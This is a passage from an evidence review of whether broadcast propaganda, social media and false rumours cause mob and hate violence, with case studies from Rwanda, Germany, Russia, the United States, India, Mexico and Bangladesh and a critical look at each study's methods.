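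Good Authority had already observed in 2011 that an average effect cannot refute Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. The two positions agree on a good deal. RTLM probably brought tens of thousands of people into the killing, but about nine in ten participants would have taken part without it. For them, the station at most helped coordinate or justify the violence.

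### *The Birth of a Nation*

*The Birth of a Nation* (1915), the first American blockbuster, is a fictional account of the founding of the Ku Klux Klan, full of racist stereotypes. The film toured the country for five years, reaching different counties at different times. Ang (2023) compared the change in violence in a county after the film arrived with the trend elsewhere over the same period, and found a sharp spike in lynchings and race riots.

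Ang said in EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023) that a showing roughly quadrupled a county's chance of a lynching or race riot over the following month. An earlier version put the figure at five times, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, where Ang teaches.

If the comparison is sound, a fourfold increase means that about three quarters of the lynchings and race riots in that month would not have happened then without the film, though some might have happened later. This share is much higher than in Rwanda, but the event is much rarer. If one county in 1,000 would have had a lynching or race riot in a given month anyway, the film would raise the number to four, and the other 996 counties would see neither. Estimates based on so few events can change a great deal when researchers make slightly different choices.

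Ang used another method to test for a lasting effect. The film could more easily be shown in counties that already had a theatre, so Ang used the locations of theatres before 1915 to predict where it went. Ang estimated that the film increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's account of the earlier version, counties on the tour were three times more likely to have a Klan chapter afterwards. Ang also found more hate crimes and hate groups in those counties a century later. The method assumes that early theatres had no other connection with support for the Klan, but counties with theatres probably differed in other ways, such as having larger towns.

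The economist Robert Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, questions all three of Ang's findings, on violence, the Klan and modern hate groups. Ang's estimate is therefore less secure than the one for Rwanda, where a placebo station and a separate survey of deaths support the main result.

Cinema audiences also watched the film together, which can create common knowledge. A county's exposure included any publicity that came with the film, so the spike measures the effect of a public event as well as the film's content.

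### Where the audience was already hostile

In Nazi Germany, the effect of propaganda depended on how people already felt about Jews. The economist Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals, using local subscription rates to check how signal strength affected listening. According to Danning, they found that Nazi broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and write antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places with a long history of antisemitism. The broadcasts had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low.

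Denunciations and letters differ from mob attacks because a person can write one alone and at little risk. The usual formula for the probability of necessity assumes that propaganda never prevents the outcome, but German radio apparently prevented some denunciations. An average over all of Germany would therefore have partly cancelled two opposite effects and understated propaganda's effect in the most hostile places.

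Danning also cites Weeraratne (2010), a study of Indonesia which found that elite campaigns against minorities led to anti-Chinese riots only where local conditions made the rhetoric relevant. A false story may therefore be necessary for a riot in a hostile town even though it would have no effect in a friendlier one.

The Rwandan results are less direct, because Yanagizawa-Drott had no measure of how hostile each village was beforehand. RTLM had less effect where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, full reception had about half the effect on total violence. This may be because literate villagers could read newspapers that opposed the government. RTLM also increased individual violence less where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because people thought it riskier to attack a bigger group.

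Hostile broadcasts can also harden listeners' opinions against the broadcasters. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) studied Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio from across the border. Danning reports that villages with better reception gave more support to extreme nationalist parties, and that a survey confirmed many Croats there listened regularly. Blouin and Mukand describe the effect as a rise in anti-Serbian sentiment. The outcome studied was political support, not violence.

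Some studies have found no effect, or less violence where media was more widespread. Danning cites research that found West German television had no effect on protests against the East German regime. Another study found less collective violence in African countries where more people owned radios, although those countries probably differ from the others in many other ways.

### What the broadcasts contained

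None of these studies isolated the effect of a single fabricated story. In Rwanda, hills determined whether a village received all of RTLM's broadcasts, from pop music to orders to kill. The hills blocked the signal before and during the genocide, so the estimate combines the effects of nine months of earlier broadcasts with those of about a hundred days of broadcasts during the killing. Some of what listeners heard was also true, including that the president was dead and the rebels were advancing.

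Much of RTLM's influence may have come from accurate statements. The new government did encourage killing and did not intend to punish the killers. The threat to Hutus who refused was also real, because the army and the militias killed thousands who opposed the genocide. A listener who believed none of the stories about Tutsi plots could still have concluded that it was safer to join in.

The placebo test cannot separate the effect of lies from that of these other messages. RTLM differed from Radio Rwanda in extremism, popularity and credibility with listeners, so the comparison shows that content mattered, but not which part of it. Nazi radio was also official propaganda, and Serbian radio was a regular service that Croats heard repeatedly. *The Birth of a Nation* was a single work, but audiences knew it was a film, and it didn't accuse anyone in their own town of a crime.

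The Rwandan percentages are a poor guide to how many people a fabricated video from an unknown account could mobilize, because such a video has no army behind it and usually lasts a few days. The closest evidence on individual messages comes from RTLM broadcasts that named particular people and places. The international tribunal's judgment lists about ten such broadcasts that were followed by attacks, mostly around Kigali. Straus thinks the link was direct, but adds that we may not know whether the attacks would have happened anyway. The names or locations that RTLM gave the killers in those cases could be entirely accurate.

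## Social media: measured effects of access and outages

Unlike RTLM's listeners, who all heard the same programmes, social media users choose much of what they see, so the people who see the most hostile posts are often those who were already hostile. If attacks on minorities are more common where more people use Facebook, the reason may be that hostile people there use Facebook.

To avoid this problem, researchers look for differences in social media use that are unrelated to local hostility, such as those caused by technical faults or accidents in a network's early history.

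### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) asked whether Facebook helped spread the hostility behind the attacks. They used two German charities' records of 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and February 2017, and divided the country into 4,466 municipalities.

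"Fanning the Flames of Hate," by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, tests whether attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in municipalities with greater exposure to far-right social media during weeks with many posts about refugees. Müller and Schwarz tracked the national mood by counting the posts each week that contained the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They measured each municipality's exposure as the share of residents who had been active on that page. The comparison controls for permanent differences between municipalities, such as a long-standing neo-Nazi scene, and for anything that affected the whole country equally in a given week.

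Attacks rose more in the exposed places. Bochum and Hannover, for example, differ by about one standard deviation in their share of AfD page users. Between a quiet week and one with heavy posting, attacks would rise more in the city with more such users, by about 35% of the national average rate. The share of AfD voters made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for page users. The pattern also held when they measured general Facebook use through Nutella's German page.

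Most of these incidents were not mob attacks. Two thirds were damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults, and 225 were arson. The category closest to crowd violence was incidents at anti-refugee demonstrations, with 339. The data do not sort attacks by the number of attackers.

Müller and Schwarz found that Facebook use was linked to arson, assault and property damage but not to demonstrations. That contrast is shaky because, relative to how often each kind of incident occurred, the estimate for demonstrations is about as large as the one for property damage, but much less precise. The study therefore leaves open whether Facebook made crowd violence more likely.

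### When the connection fails

Alarming news might still explain the differences between municipalities, because it might produce both more posts and more attacks, and it might anger people most in places with many AfD page users. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined what happened when people could not get online.

German internet connections were poor by European standards, and a fault at one provider could cut off a town for days. Using customers' reports of faults that lasted at least 24 hours, Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. The frequency of faults was unrelated to the number of AfD page users or the number of attacks. Fewer posts and comments came from the affected places during outages, so people did not compensate by using their phones.

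Attacks normally increased with the number of posts about refugees. In municipalities with an internet outage, this relationship disappeared, and attacks were about 70% below the average. Eight nationwide Facebook failures had a similar effect on the relationship. The rest of the internet kept working during these failures, so it is less likely that the effect came from would-be attackers staying home to fix their connection or from losing access to other websites.

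The 70% figure rests on very few attacks. The average municipality had about 0.007 attacks a week, and at that rate only about two attacks would coincide with the 313 outages. To check for coincidence, Müller and Schwarz placed 313 imaginary outages at random and repeated this 500 times. The real result was statistically stronger than 97% of the imaginary ones. They also report similar results from a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 outages, though only about eight attacks would normally coincide with that many. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the true effect could be far from 70%.

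An outage might also delay an attack without preventing it. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that short-term results of this kind could reflect attackers moving their crimes to days with more xenophobic content.

Müller and Schwarz see Facebook as a channel that spreads hostility with deeper sources, and they do not say that social media creates such crimes "out of thin air". The link disappears during outages, which supports their reading.

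### Governments that switch the network off

Governments sometimes block social media or cut off the internet. Sri Lanka blocked Facebook and messaging services during anti-Muslim riots in March 2018 and again after the Easter bombings of 2019. Indian authorities often suspend mobile internet in districts where they expect disorder.

Unlike cable breaks, internet shutdowns usually happen because officials expect violence or already see it, so the effect of a shutdown is very hard to measure. Suppose officials cut off the 50 tensest of 1,000 districts. Riots would otherwise have occurred in 20% of those 50, and the shutdown prevents half of them. Riots then occur in 10% of the districts without internet and, say, 2% of the others. A simple comparison would suggest that the shutdown multiplied the risk of a riot by five, even though it halved the risk.

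Comparing the same district before and after a shutdown can make the shutdown look more or less effective than it was. If officials act while a riot is still growing, violence may hold steady or keep rising for a day even if the shutdown helps. If they act at the riot's peak, violence will fall even if the shutdown does nothing.

A shutdown could also make violence worse. It blocks corrections and appeals for calm as well as rumours, and it leaves frightened people unable to check whether a reported attack happened. The blackout may also convince them that something serious is under way. A shutdown disrupts little once a crowd has gathered, because people who have already agreed where to meet no longer need the network.

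The German outages are a poor guide to the effects of ordered shutdowns. They occurred independently of local tension, and people had no reason to see a provider's fault as a sign of danger. A good study of shutdowns would need a similar element of chance, which it might get by comparing neighbouring towns on either side of a shutdown order's boundary.

### Early users of Twitter and VK

Twitter gained many early users at the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, so some American counties took it up earlier than others for reasons unconnected with their politics. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) uses these early adopters to isolate differences in Twitter use between counties. Counties with more Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, which Donald Trump won.

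Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted more hate crimes over the next few days. They also predicted more xenophobic tweets by his followers and more mentions of Muslims on cable news, so some of the effect may have reached people through television.

The American Economic Association notes that heavier Twitter use was not associated with more anti-Muslim hate crime before 2015. After the campaign began, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 7% more such crimes a year. Twitter was already popular before 2015, so access alone does not explain the change. What people read there, or the wider political climate, must also have mattered.

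Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed the main findings, but gave the increase as 32% rather than 7%. The difference may come from the method, because the Association presents the 7% as a simple comparison that other differences between counties could distort, then describes a more careful technique. The main outcome is the number of anti-Muslim hate crimes, which does not separate attacks by groups from other hate crimes.

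Bursztyn and colleagues studied VK's effect on an outcome closer to group violence. As in the research on VK and protest, they isolated the effect using the home cities of the founder's fellow students, with the corrected distances. The student numbers are a fairly weak predictor of VK use, so they also calculated confidence intervals that allow for this.

The SOVA Center, a Russian organisation, recorded murders, beatings, other assaults and death threats motivated by hatred. Bursztyn and colleagues used its records to count the victims in 625 cities from 2007 to 2015. To measure nationalism before VK existed, they took each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party.

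In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more hate crime. By the formula for the probability of necessity, about 18% of the hate crime in such a city would not have happened without the extra users (0.217 divided by 1.217). Where Rodina had done worst, more VK users made no difference. Across all cities there was no consistent average effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect of Nazi radio had similarly depended on earlier hostility.

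There are two main reasons to doubt the result. First, hate crimes may be more likely to be recorded where more people discuss them online. If so, the effect should be largest in small towns with few journalists, and it should grow as VK spread. Bursztyn and colleagues found neither pattern. Second, cities where VK became popular may already have been more violent. Bursztyn and colleagues found no positive effect of later VK use on hate crime in 2004–2006, but the records for those years are incomplete.

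They also used the description of each crime to work out how many people had carried it out. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if VK helped people find others willing to join in. It also appeared for ethnic hate crimes committed by one person, so coordination probably doesn't explain all of it. Crimes with several perpetrators may also be much smaller than riots, such as a beating by three men.

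Bursztyn and colleagues also looked for persuasion. In 2018 they surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities, asking each person only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Half the lists included an extra statement about feeling "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with the extra statement, without anyone having to admit it. The estimated share was 38%, compared with 33% when people were asked directly.

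The study estimates that 10% more VK users raised the hidden share of hostile residents by 9.5 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because if the same relationship held for larger differences, a city with 50% more users would have about twice as many hostile residents. The direction is plausible, but the estimate is only borderline significant, so the study is better evidence that VK changed behaviour than that it changed attitudes by this much.

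### Germany's law against online hate

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act to test whether less hatred online leads to fewer attacks. The law threatened large social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly.

To check that the law had changed what people saw, they first scored tweets about refugees with Google software that estimates how offensive readers would find a text. After the law, the scores fell by 19% of the average among the users who had previously been most offensive, and by 5% among followers of the AfD. Some of the fall reflects deleted tweets, and some may reflect users becoming more careful.

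Jiménez Durán and colleagues then compared attacks on refugees in municipalities with many and few AfD followers on Facebook, before and after the law. Trends were similar until late 2017, after which attacks fell more where the AfD had more followers. The researchers estimate a fall of 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. This may be an underestimate, because they interpret a change in a transformed count as a percentage, which is unreliable when most places have no attacks in most quarters. Relative to the average of the same transformed count, the fall is about 7%. For comparison, they cite the 2021 version of the Facebook study, in which one standard deviation more AfD users was associated with a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week.

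The fall in attacks is hard to attribute to a fading refugee crisis, because arrivals had slowed in March 2016, more than a year before the law. A competing explanation would also have to account for why, after the law, attacks fell in places with many AfD Facebook users but rose, relative to other places, in those with many AfD voters.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany as a whole with a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate crime had previously tracked Germany's. They estimated that the law prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year, including those against people other than refugees. This estimate is less secure because it would include the effects of any other change particular to Germany after 2017.

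Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law reduced attacks partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate. Attacks with several perpetrators fell twice as much as attacks with one. A long-running German survey found no improvement in attitudes to refugees among social media users, even among AfD supporters. Use of the regulated platforms rose by about 8% compared with other websites and countries, so the law did not work by driving people off them.

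They could count the perpetrators in only 9% of incidents, however. The fall may also look larger for group attacks only because these were more common among the incidents they could classify. Very few of the incidents involved crowds. An earlier version of the study (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) lists 7,815 cases of property damage and 1,693 assaults, but only 72 incidents at protests. The law may well have reduced attacks by small groups, but the study includes too few riots to judge its effect on them.

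### Changing the feed for two million people

Changing a platform's recommendation algorithm is another way to vary users' exposure to hatred. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran an experiment on an Indian video platform with about 200 million users. The platform showed randomly picked posts to two million randomly chosen users, while six million others kept their personalized recommendations.

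Kalra counted "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that Google's software rated as abusive, with a focus on hostility towards India's Muslims. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer of them. But these users spent 35% less time on the platform and were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Those who had previously been most exposed to toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms.

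In a later survey of more than 8,000 users, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable. The survey was large enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. A month may be too short to undo years of exposure, but the results suggest that people who want hateful content will look for it.

The study randomly assigned which users received random posts, which gives it the cleanest design of the social media studies covered here. However, it measured only online behaviour and survey answers, and it was not designed to detect effects on coordination. If only one user in a hundred sees a different feed, nearly all of that person's neighbours see the usual posts, and a crowd could still gather. Bursztyn and colleagues compared whole cities partly because randomly assigning individuals cannot show how a network connects people who live near one another.

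### Hostile posts and false claims

The studies in Germany, Russia and the United States use variation in access to a network or in the amount of hostile content on it, not in exposure to fabricated items. Müller and Schwarz counted every AfD page post that contained the word "refugee", whether it contained a lie, linked to an accurate crime report or expressed an opinion. In a later version of the Facebook study, Müller and Schwarz (2020) found that right-wing posts used narrower and more loaded content than news reports, which is evidence of slant rather than inaccuracy.

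The difference also matters for prevention. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest that language models could "soften" hateful posts, which would distort discussion less than deleting them. But a polite post that falsely accuses a refugee of killing a child might need no softening and could still lead a crowd to attack an innocent person.

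For weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Trump falsely claimed that fraud had cost him the presidential election. In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026) used variation in Twitter use that was plausibly unrelated to politics, and found that more Twitter use predicted participation in the attack, belief in election fraud and support for the rioters. After Twitter deleted Trump's account, his supporters posted fewer public claims of election fraud, but their private beliefs about the election hardly changed.

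This is the best evidence in the group that social media can increase participation in collective violence organised around a falsehood. However, it measures the effect of Twitter as a whole, including practical information about the rally and contact with other supporters. The claim also came from a sitting president, who repeated it at a rally shortly before the attack, so there is little reason to expect the same response to an anonymous fake.

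Twitter removed many accounts after the January 6th attack on the US Capitol. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* followed more than 500,000 active users and found that misinformation from both the removed accounts and their followers spread less. The study did not measure violence, and the size of the removals' effect on misinformation is unknown because other events after the attack could also have reduced it.

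A more detailed analysis of the same day provides weaker evidence about cause. According to PsyPost, Li, King and Uzzi coded violence in more than 1,100 videos from the Capitol and matched it, in five-minute intervals, to Trump's 16 tweets that day and more than 7,500 tweets with the hashtag #StopTheSteal. They tested for Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another. Trump's negative tweets preceded more severe and longer violence, but violence also predicted the tone of later posts. Someone watching the riot on television could tweet about it, and the tweet could then appear to predict what happened next. Uzzi told PsyPost that it is impossible to determine whether the connection is causal.

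Two other studies measure false or conspiratorial claims more directly, but exposure to the claims was not random in either. *The Influences of Misinformation on Incidences of Politically Motivated Violence in Europe* (Rulis, 2024) matched confirmed cases of false news that crossed borders with daily records of political violence between January 2016 and May 2022. Several kinds of violence were more common when there was more misinformation. The link was more reliable for civilian attacks on the government than for violence between civilians, the kind that false accusations against a minority would be expected to produce. Political tension may also explain the link, since people invent more stories in a crisis and fact-checkers look harder for them.

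Aziani, Lo Giudice and Shadman Yazdi (2025), in *Conspiracy to Commit*, tested whether Google searches for 36 conspiracy theories helped a neural network predict weekly hate crimes in Michigan from 2015 to 2019. Most of the theories showed no clear connection with hate crime, but searches for a few improved the predictions, including the "Great Replacement", the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. The effects appeared two to three weeks after searches changed, which is too slow to explain violence that breaks out the same night a story spreads. With 36 theories, one or two would be expected to pass an ordinary significance test by chance, so the positive results need confirmation in another state or period.

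## Mob attacks on people wrongly accused

A crowd that mistakes a passing stranger for a kidnapper can attack within minutes of the accusation. The crowd usually has no earlier quarrel with the victim, and nobody has planned the violence. A false story is therefore more likely to have triggered the violence here than in a riot.

### Child-kidnapping rumours in India

In 2017 mobs in Singhbhum, in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, killed at least nine people in nine days. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, a fake message had warned of "child lifters" who stole children for their organs. Traffickers had taken girls from the state and forced them into slavery elsewhere, so the warning was easy to believe.

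Similar messages spread across the country in 2018. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* describes a clip that went viral in June, in which a man on a motorbike appears to snatch a child from a street. The accompanying messages placed the scene in Bangalore. The clip came from a child-safety film made by a Pakistani welfare group, but someone had cut the ending, in which the man brings the child back and holds up a sign about how quickly a kidnapper can strike in Karachi. The BBC estimates that mobs then killed about ten people.

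The Karachi clip cannot explain the killings of 2017 or the spring of 2018, which came before it. Another video showed a photograph of dead children from Syria with a voiceover about organ thieves. Without the Karachi clip, several others would still have spread the kidnapping rumour, so the clip's probability of necessity is lower than that of the rumour as a whole.

The Round Table quotes a resident of Tripura, in the north-east, who said that videos of lynchings elsewhere also "gave wings to the rumours", because viewers thought the victims were captured kidnappers. One mob in Tripura killed Sukanta Chakrabarty, whom the state government had hired to tell villagers that the rumours were false.

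Without official data, journalists compiled their own counts. The data-journalism organisation IndiaSpend searched English-language news reports and found 69 attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018. Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018) published the results, although IndiaSpend's separate figures for the two years add up to 35 deaths, not 33. The BBC counted only fatal attacks linked to social media rumours and found 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. BOOM's *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23* covers 18 fatal incidents in the first half of 2018. All these counts probably miss some attacks. For example, IndiaSpend lists seven deaths in all of Jharkhand, fewer than the Centre for Internet & Society reports for one district.

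IndiaSpend found only one such attack between 2010 and 2016, but the large apparent increase since then doesn't show that mob violence rose overall. Its database includes an attack only if the crowd suspected kidnapping, so without kidnapping rumours the total would be close to zero by definition. Testing for an overall rise would require a reliable count of all mob killings. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, or about 150 a year. An extra 33 deaths in 18 months could be hard to detect against that background.

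### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

The attack in Rainpada gives better evidence than these totals of what would have happened without the videos. Rainpada is a hamlet of about 1,000 people in Dhule district, Maharashtra, in western India. Many young people there had cheap smartphones, and in the evenings they climbed the nearby hills, where the signal was stronger, to swap videos. Relatives and friends who had moved to the cities forwarded the kidnapping videos to village groups. Sakharam Pawar, a village council member who had no smartphone, heard the rumours from his neighbours.

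Villagers in Mullangi, six miles away, had stopped working in the fields because they were afraid to leave their children alone. Parents in the area kept children out of school or sent them to relatives.

On the morning of Sunday 1 July, five men from the Nath Gosavi, a nomadic community, got off a bus near Rainpada on their way to its weekly market. According to the police, one of them offered biscuits to a nine-year-old girl. A 22-year-old student raised the alarm and began questioning the men, and others joined in.

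At about 9:30 Sakharam Pawar heard a noise and took it for a drunken brawl. When the screams grew louder he went to look, and found about 40 people beating five men with stones, slippers and their fists while a few hundred others cheered. Dozens were filming and posting the videos to WhatsApp. The beating lasted about an hour, although a small group pleaded with the crowd to wait for the police, who were ten miles away. Pawar and a few others got the men into the council office, locked them in and barred the windows. The crowd broke down the door and killed all five.

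The accounts differ on some details. The Wire reports that police said the men arrived at 11 o'clock, and the journalist Aditi Tandon describes a mob of more than 3,000, three times the hamlet's population. Frontline asks how a crowd could reach such a remote place in less than an hour. Phones are a likely explanation, but so is the weekly market.

Police arrested 28 people, 26 of whom were aged between 20 and 25 and used WhatsApp. Lawyers for some of the accused said their clients had believed the men were kidnappers. Defendants in a murder case have good reason to say so, but the parents in Mullangi, who had no crime to excuse, gave up work and schooling because of the rumour. This suggests that people in the area believed it strongly enough to act on it.

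Without the rumour, the five men would almost certainly have reached the market. No account mentions an earlier quarrel, and offering a child a biscuit does not normally cause alarm. Pawar said the village had no history of violence, so the same crowd would also have been unlikely to kill someone else that summer. The probability of necessity for these five deaths therefore seems close to one.

### Were the victims chosen by prejudice?

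The criminologist Vijay Raghavan told IndiaSpend that the violence was "clearly being orchestrated by vested interests" and that fear of kidnapping did not motivate the instigators, because the attacks did not match the official kidnapping figures. Uttar Pradesh recorded the most child abductions in 2016 but does not appear in IndiaSpend's list of attacks, while Jharkhand ranked 19th for abductions and had the most deaths from the attacks. However, one would also expect this mismatch if frightened people were reacting to a false story.

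In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji, Bhat and colleagues studied who passes such stories on. In 2019 their team at the London School of Economics held interviews and focus groups with about 275 WhatsApp users in four Indian states and examined more than 1,000 messages. Hindu men from upper and middle castes who were comfortable with technology were the most likely to share hateful falsehoods about Muslims and Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy. They did so mainly out of prejudice rather than for lack of digital skills.

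The prejudice finding fits accusations about cows better than rumours about child kidnapping, though it is sometimes used to explain the WhatsApp killings in general. Banaji and colleagues concluded that people forwarded the kidnapping rumours because they mistrusted strangers and trusted whoever had sent the message, and that the victims followed no clear pattern of caste or religion. For accusations about cows, Badrinathan and colleagues also found that a correction left approval of the attack unchanged.

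The study is limited as evidence about violence because nobody in the focus groups admitted to spreading falsehoods deliberately, and the interviews explain why people share messages but not why a few of them go on to kill. Banaji and colleagues think public debate has overestimated the influence of the technology and underestimated that of television, politicians and local conditions.

Prejudice still affected who counted as a suspicious stranger. The victims included nomads, beggars and people with mental illness. In Odisha, which had the most attacks, Scroll.in quotes a claim that police had added to the fear by often naming certain tribes in unsolved cases. The state's police chief denied this. The law had classed these tribes as criminal until the 1950s. Without the rumour, people like the Nath Gosavi would probably still have faced suspicion and harassment, but fatal beatings are much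 rarer.

### Acatlán, 2018

On 29 August 2018 a crowd in Acatlán, in the Mexican state of Puebla, burned two men outside a police station. Ricardo Flores, a 21-year-old law student, and his uncle Alberto had driven to a nearby village to buy building materials and stopped for a few beers near a school. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When fake news kills* (2018), rumours were circulating online about two child snatchers in an SUV, and the two men had arrived in one. Villagers tied them up and beat them. Some wanted to kill them there, but others took them to Acatlán.

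The BBC's *Burned to death because of a rumour on WhatsApp* reports that police officers repeatedly told the growing crowd that the men were only minor offenders. One man broadcast live on Facebook from outside the station and called on the town to come. Another rang the town hall bells to warn people that the police were going to release the prisoners. A third walked through the crowd with a loudspeaker, collecting money for petrol. The crowd then forced the gate and dragged the men out.

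The officers gave a true correction at the scene before the killing. It failed largely because many people in the area distrusted the police and saw a release as further proof that criminals go unpunished. An official warning also failed in the state of Hidalgo, where a mob killed two people the next day, soon after the authorities there had used Twitter to warn that the kidnapping messages were a hoax.

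The two men fitted the rumour by chance, and without it they would probably have driven home. It is much less clear that the rumour increased the number of lynchings in Puebla, because crowds there could have found other suspects without WhatsApp. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, theirs was the state's tenth mob lynching that year. PROFMEX's *Mexico dos hombres linchados no habrian cometido delitos* reports that in 2015 residents of Ajalpan, also in Puebla, beat to death two young men who were surveying people about tortillas, after a rumour that they stole children. Most attacks start with a more ordinary accusation. In 2023 the state's human rights commission, CDH Puebla, found 39 cases in press reports, of which 87% began over property crime.

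The national figures are more compatible with an effect. Mexico's National Human Rights Commission (CNDH, 2019) counted 43 lynching cases in 2015, 59 in 2016, 60 in 2017 and 174 in 2018. The 2018 jump coincided with the kidnapping messages. But the published totals do not show what each crowd believed, and part of the increase could reflect growing anger about crime or closer press attention.

Such attacks do not depend on smartphones either. According to the CNDH (2025), villagers in Canoa, also in Puebla, attacked a small group of university workers in September 1968 on the instructions of the local priest, at a time of intense fear of communists. The attack is a good argument against blaming phones for mob violence in general, but a weaker one against blaming false stories, because the priest had spread one among the villagers.

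### Bangladesh and the Paris suburbs, 2019

In July 2019 a rumour spread in Bangladesh that the builders of the Padma Bridge needed human heads as a sacrifice. BBC's *Bangladesh lynchings* reports that mobs killed eight people they suspected of kidnapping children for this purpose, and attacked more than 30 others. One of the dead was Taslima Begum, a mother of two, whom a crowd beat to death outside a school. The police said none of the eight was a kidnapper.

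Global Voices' *Fake news about “human sacrifices” for the Padma Bridge leads to violence* (2019) reports that the bridge authority denied the rumour on 9 July. A real crime then seemed to confirm the rumour. Prothom Alo's *Lynched by the mob, but innocent* reports that on 18 July a crowd in Netrakona killed a man who was running away with a child's head in a bag. More fatal beatings followed. The police figure of eight innocent victims presumably excludes the man killed in Netrakona.

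A murder like that might have caused a panic about kidnappers even without the bridge story. Mob lynchings were already common in the country, according to Business Recorder, and National Herald's *Human sacrifice bridge rumours spark Bangladesh lynchings* notes that similar rumours had accompanied earlier bridges. So some of the eight people might have died anyway, or others in their place. But a woman outside a school is an unlikely target unless the crowd already thinks that kidnappers are hunting for children, and people had been hearing that rumour for weeks.

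In March 2019, online posts warned of kidnappers in a white van in the suburbs north-east of Paris. Groups then attacked Roma in Clichy-sous-Bois and Bobigny and set fire to vehicles. Nobody died. The police said no kidnapping had taken place and arrested about 20 people. The posts probably determined the timing of the attacks, but the claim that Roma steal children is centuries old and had already made them a target. The attacks were therefore closer to a riot against a minority than to the killings in Rainpada, and another accusation, such as theft, could more easily have replaced the rumour.

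### WhatsApp's forwarding limits as a test

If forwarded messages cause killings, making them harder to forward should reduce the killings. On 19 July 2018, less than three weeks after the Rainpada attack, WhatsApp announced in *More changes to forwarding* (2018) that it would test a forwarding limit of five chats at once in India. It also removed a button there that made photos and videos quicker to forward. It extended the limit to the rest of the world in January 2019, and in April 2020 it restricted messages that users had already forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

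The limits seem to have reduced forwarding. WhatsApp reported a 25% fall in total forwards worldwide after the earlier limits, and a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages in the weeks after the 2020 change (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits*, 2020). Both figures cover recipes and jokes as well as rumours, so they do not measure how much less often people saw false accusations.

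*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated forwarding limits on networks built from real public groups, including 5,839 in India. In the model, a message spreads like an infection, but each person can forward it to only a limited number of groups. Stricter limits slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but a highly viral message still reached nearly everyone. In one simulation using the actual timing of Indian posts, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes despite the five-chat limit.

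Such a delay would matter little for a general warning that circulates for weeks before an attack, as it did around Rainpada. It could matter more for the message that gathers the crowd, but a message such as "the kidnappers are here" needs to reach only one village group, and people can then spread it by shouting or ringing a bell. The limit also did not apply on phones with older versions of the app. Only one of the dozen phones BuzzFeed News checked around Rainpada had the latest version, because people copied apps from one another instead of downloading updates.

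The attacks declined, but the decline seems to have begun too early for WhatsApp's limits to explain it. IndiaSpend had counted 61 attacks in 2018 by 6 July, including nine in the first six days of July. Its sister publication FactChecker later counted 69 for the whole year, in a report republished by Scroll.in, which leaves about eight after 6 July. At the early July rate, there would have been 18 attacks in the 12 days before WhatsApp announced the limits. Even if all eight took place in those 12 days, the rate had more than halved before the limits existed.

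Some of this decline may not be real, since newspapers could have stopped reporting the attacks once the story was no longer new. If it was real, it has several other possible explanations. Police had arrested at least 181 people over earlier attacks, and on 5 July the home ministry told every state to act. WhatsApp bought newspaper advertisements and began to label forwarded messages. The rumour may also have died out on its own, as it had in Jharkhand the year before. As with internet shutdowns, measures taken near the peak of the violence can look effective even if they have no effect.

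In August 2019, with the five-chat limit in force, mobs in the state of Bihar killed five people in eight attacks over the same kind of rumour. Police in Patna, the state capital, knew of at least 12 attacks in the 15 days to 5 August, which suggests that the newspaper counts miss many attacks. No child had gone missing in the affected areas. The limit was not enough to prevent such attacks, although there might have been more without it.

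## Riots after a false report

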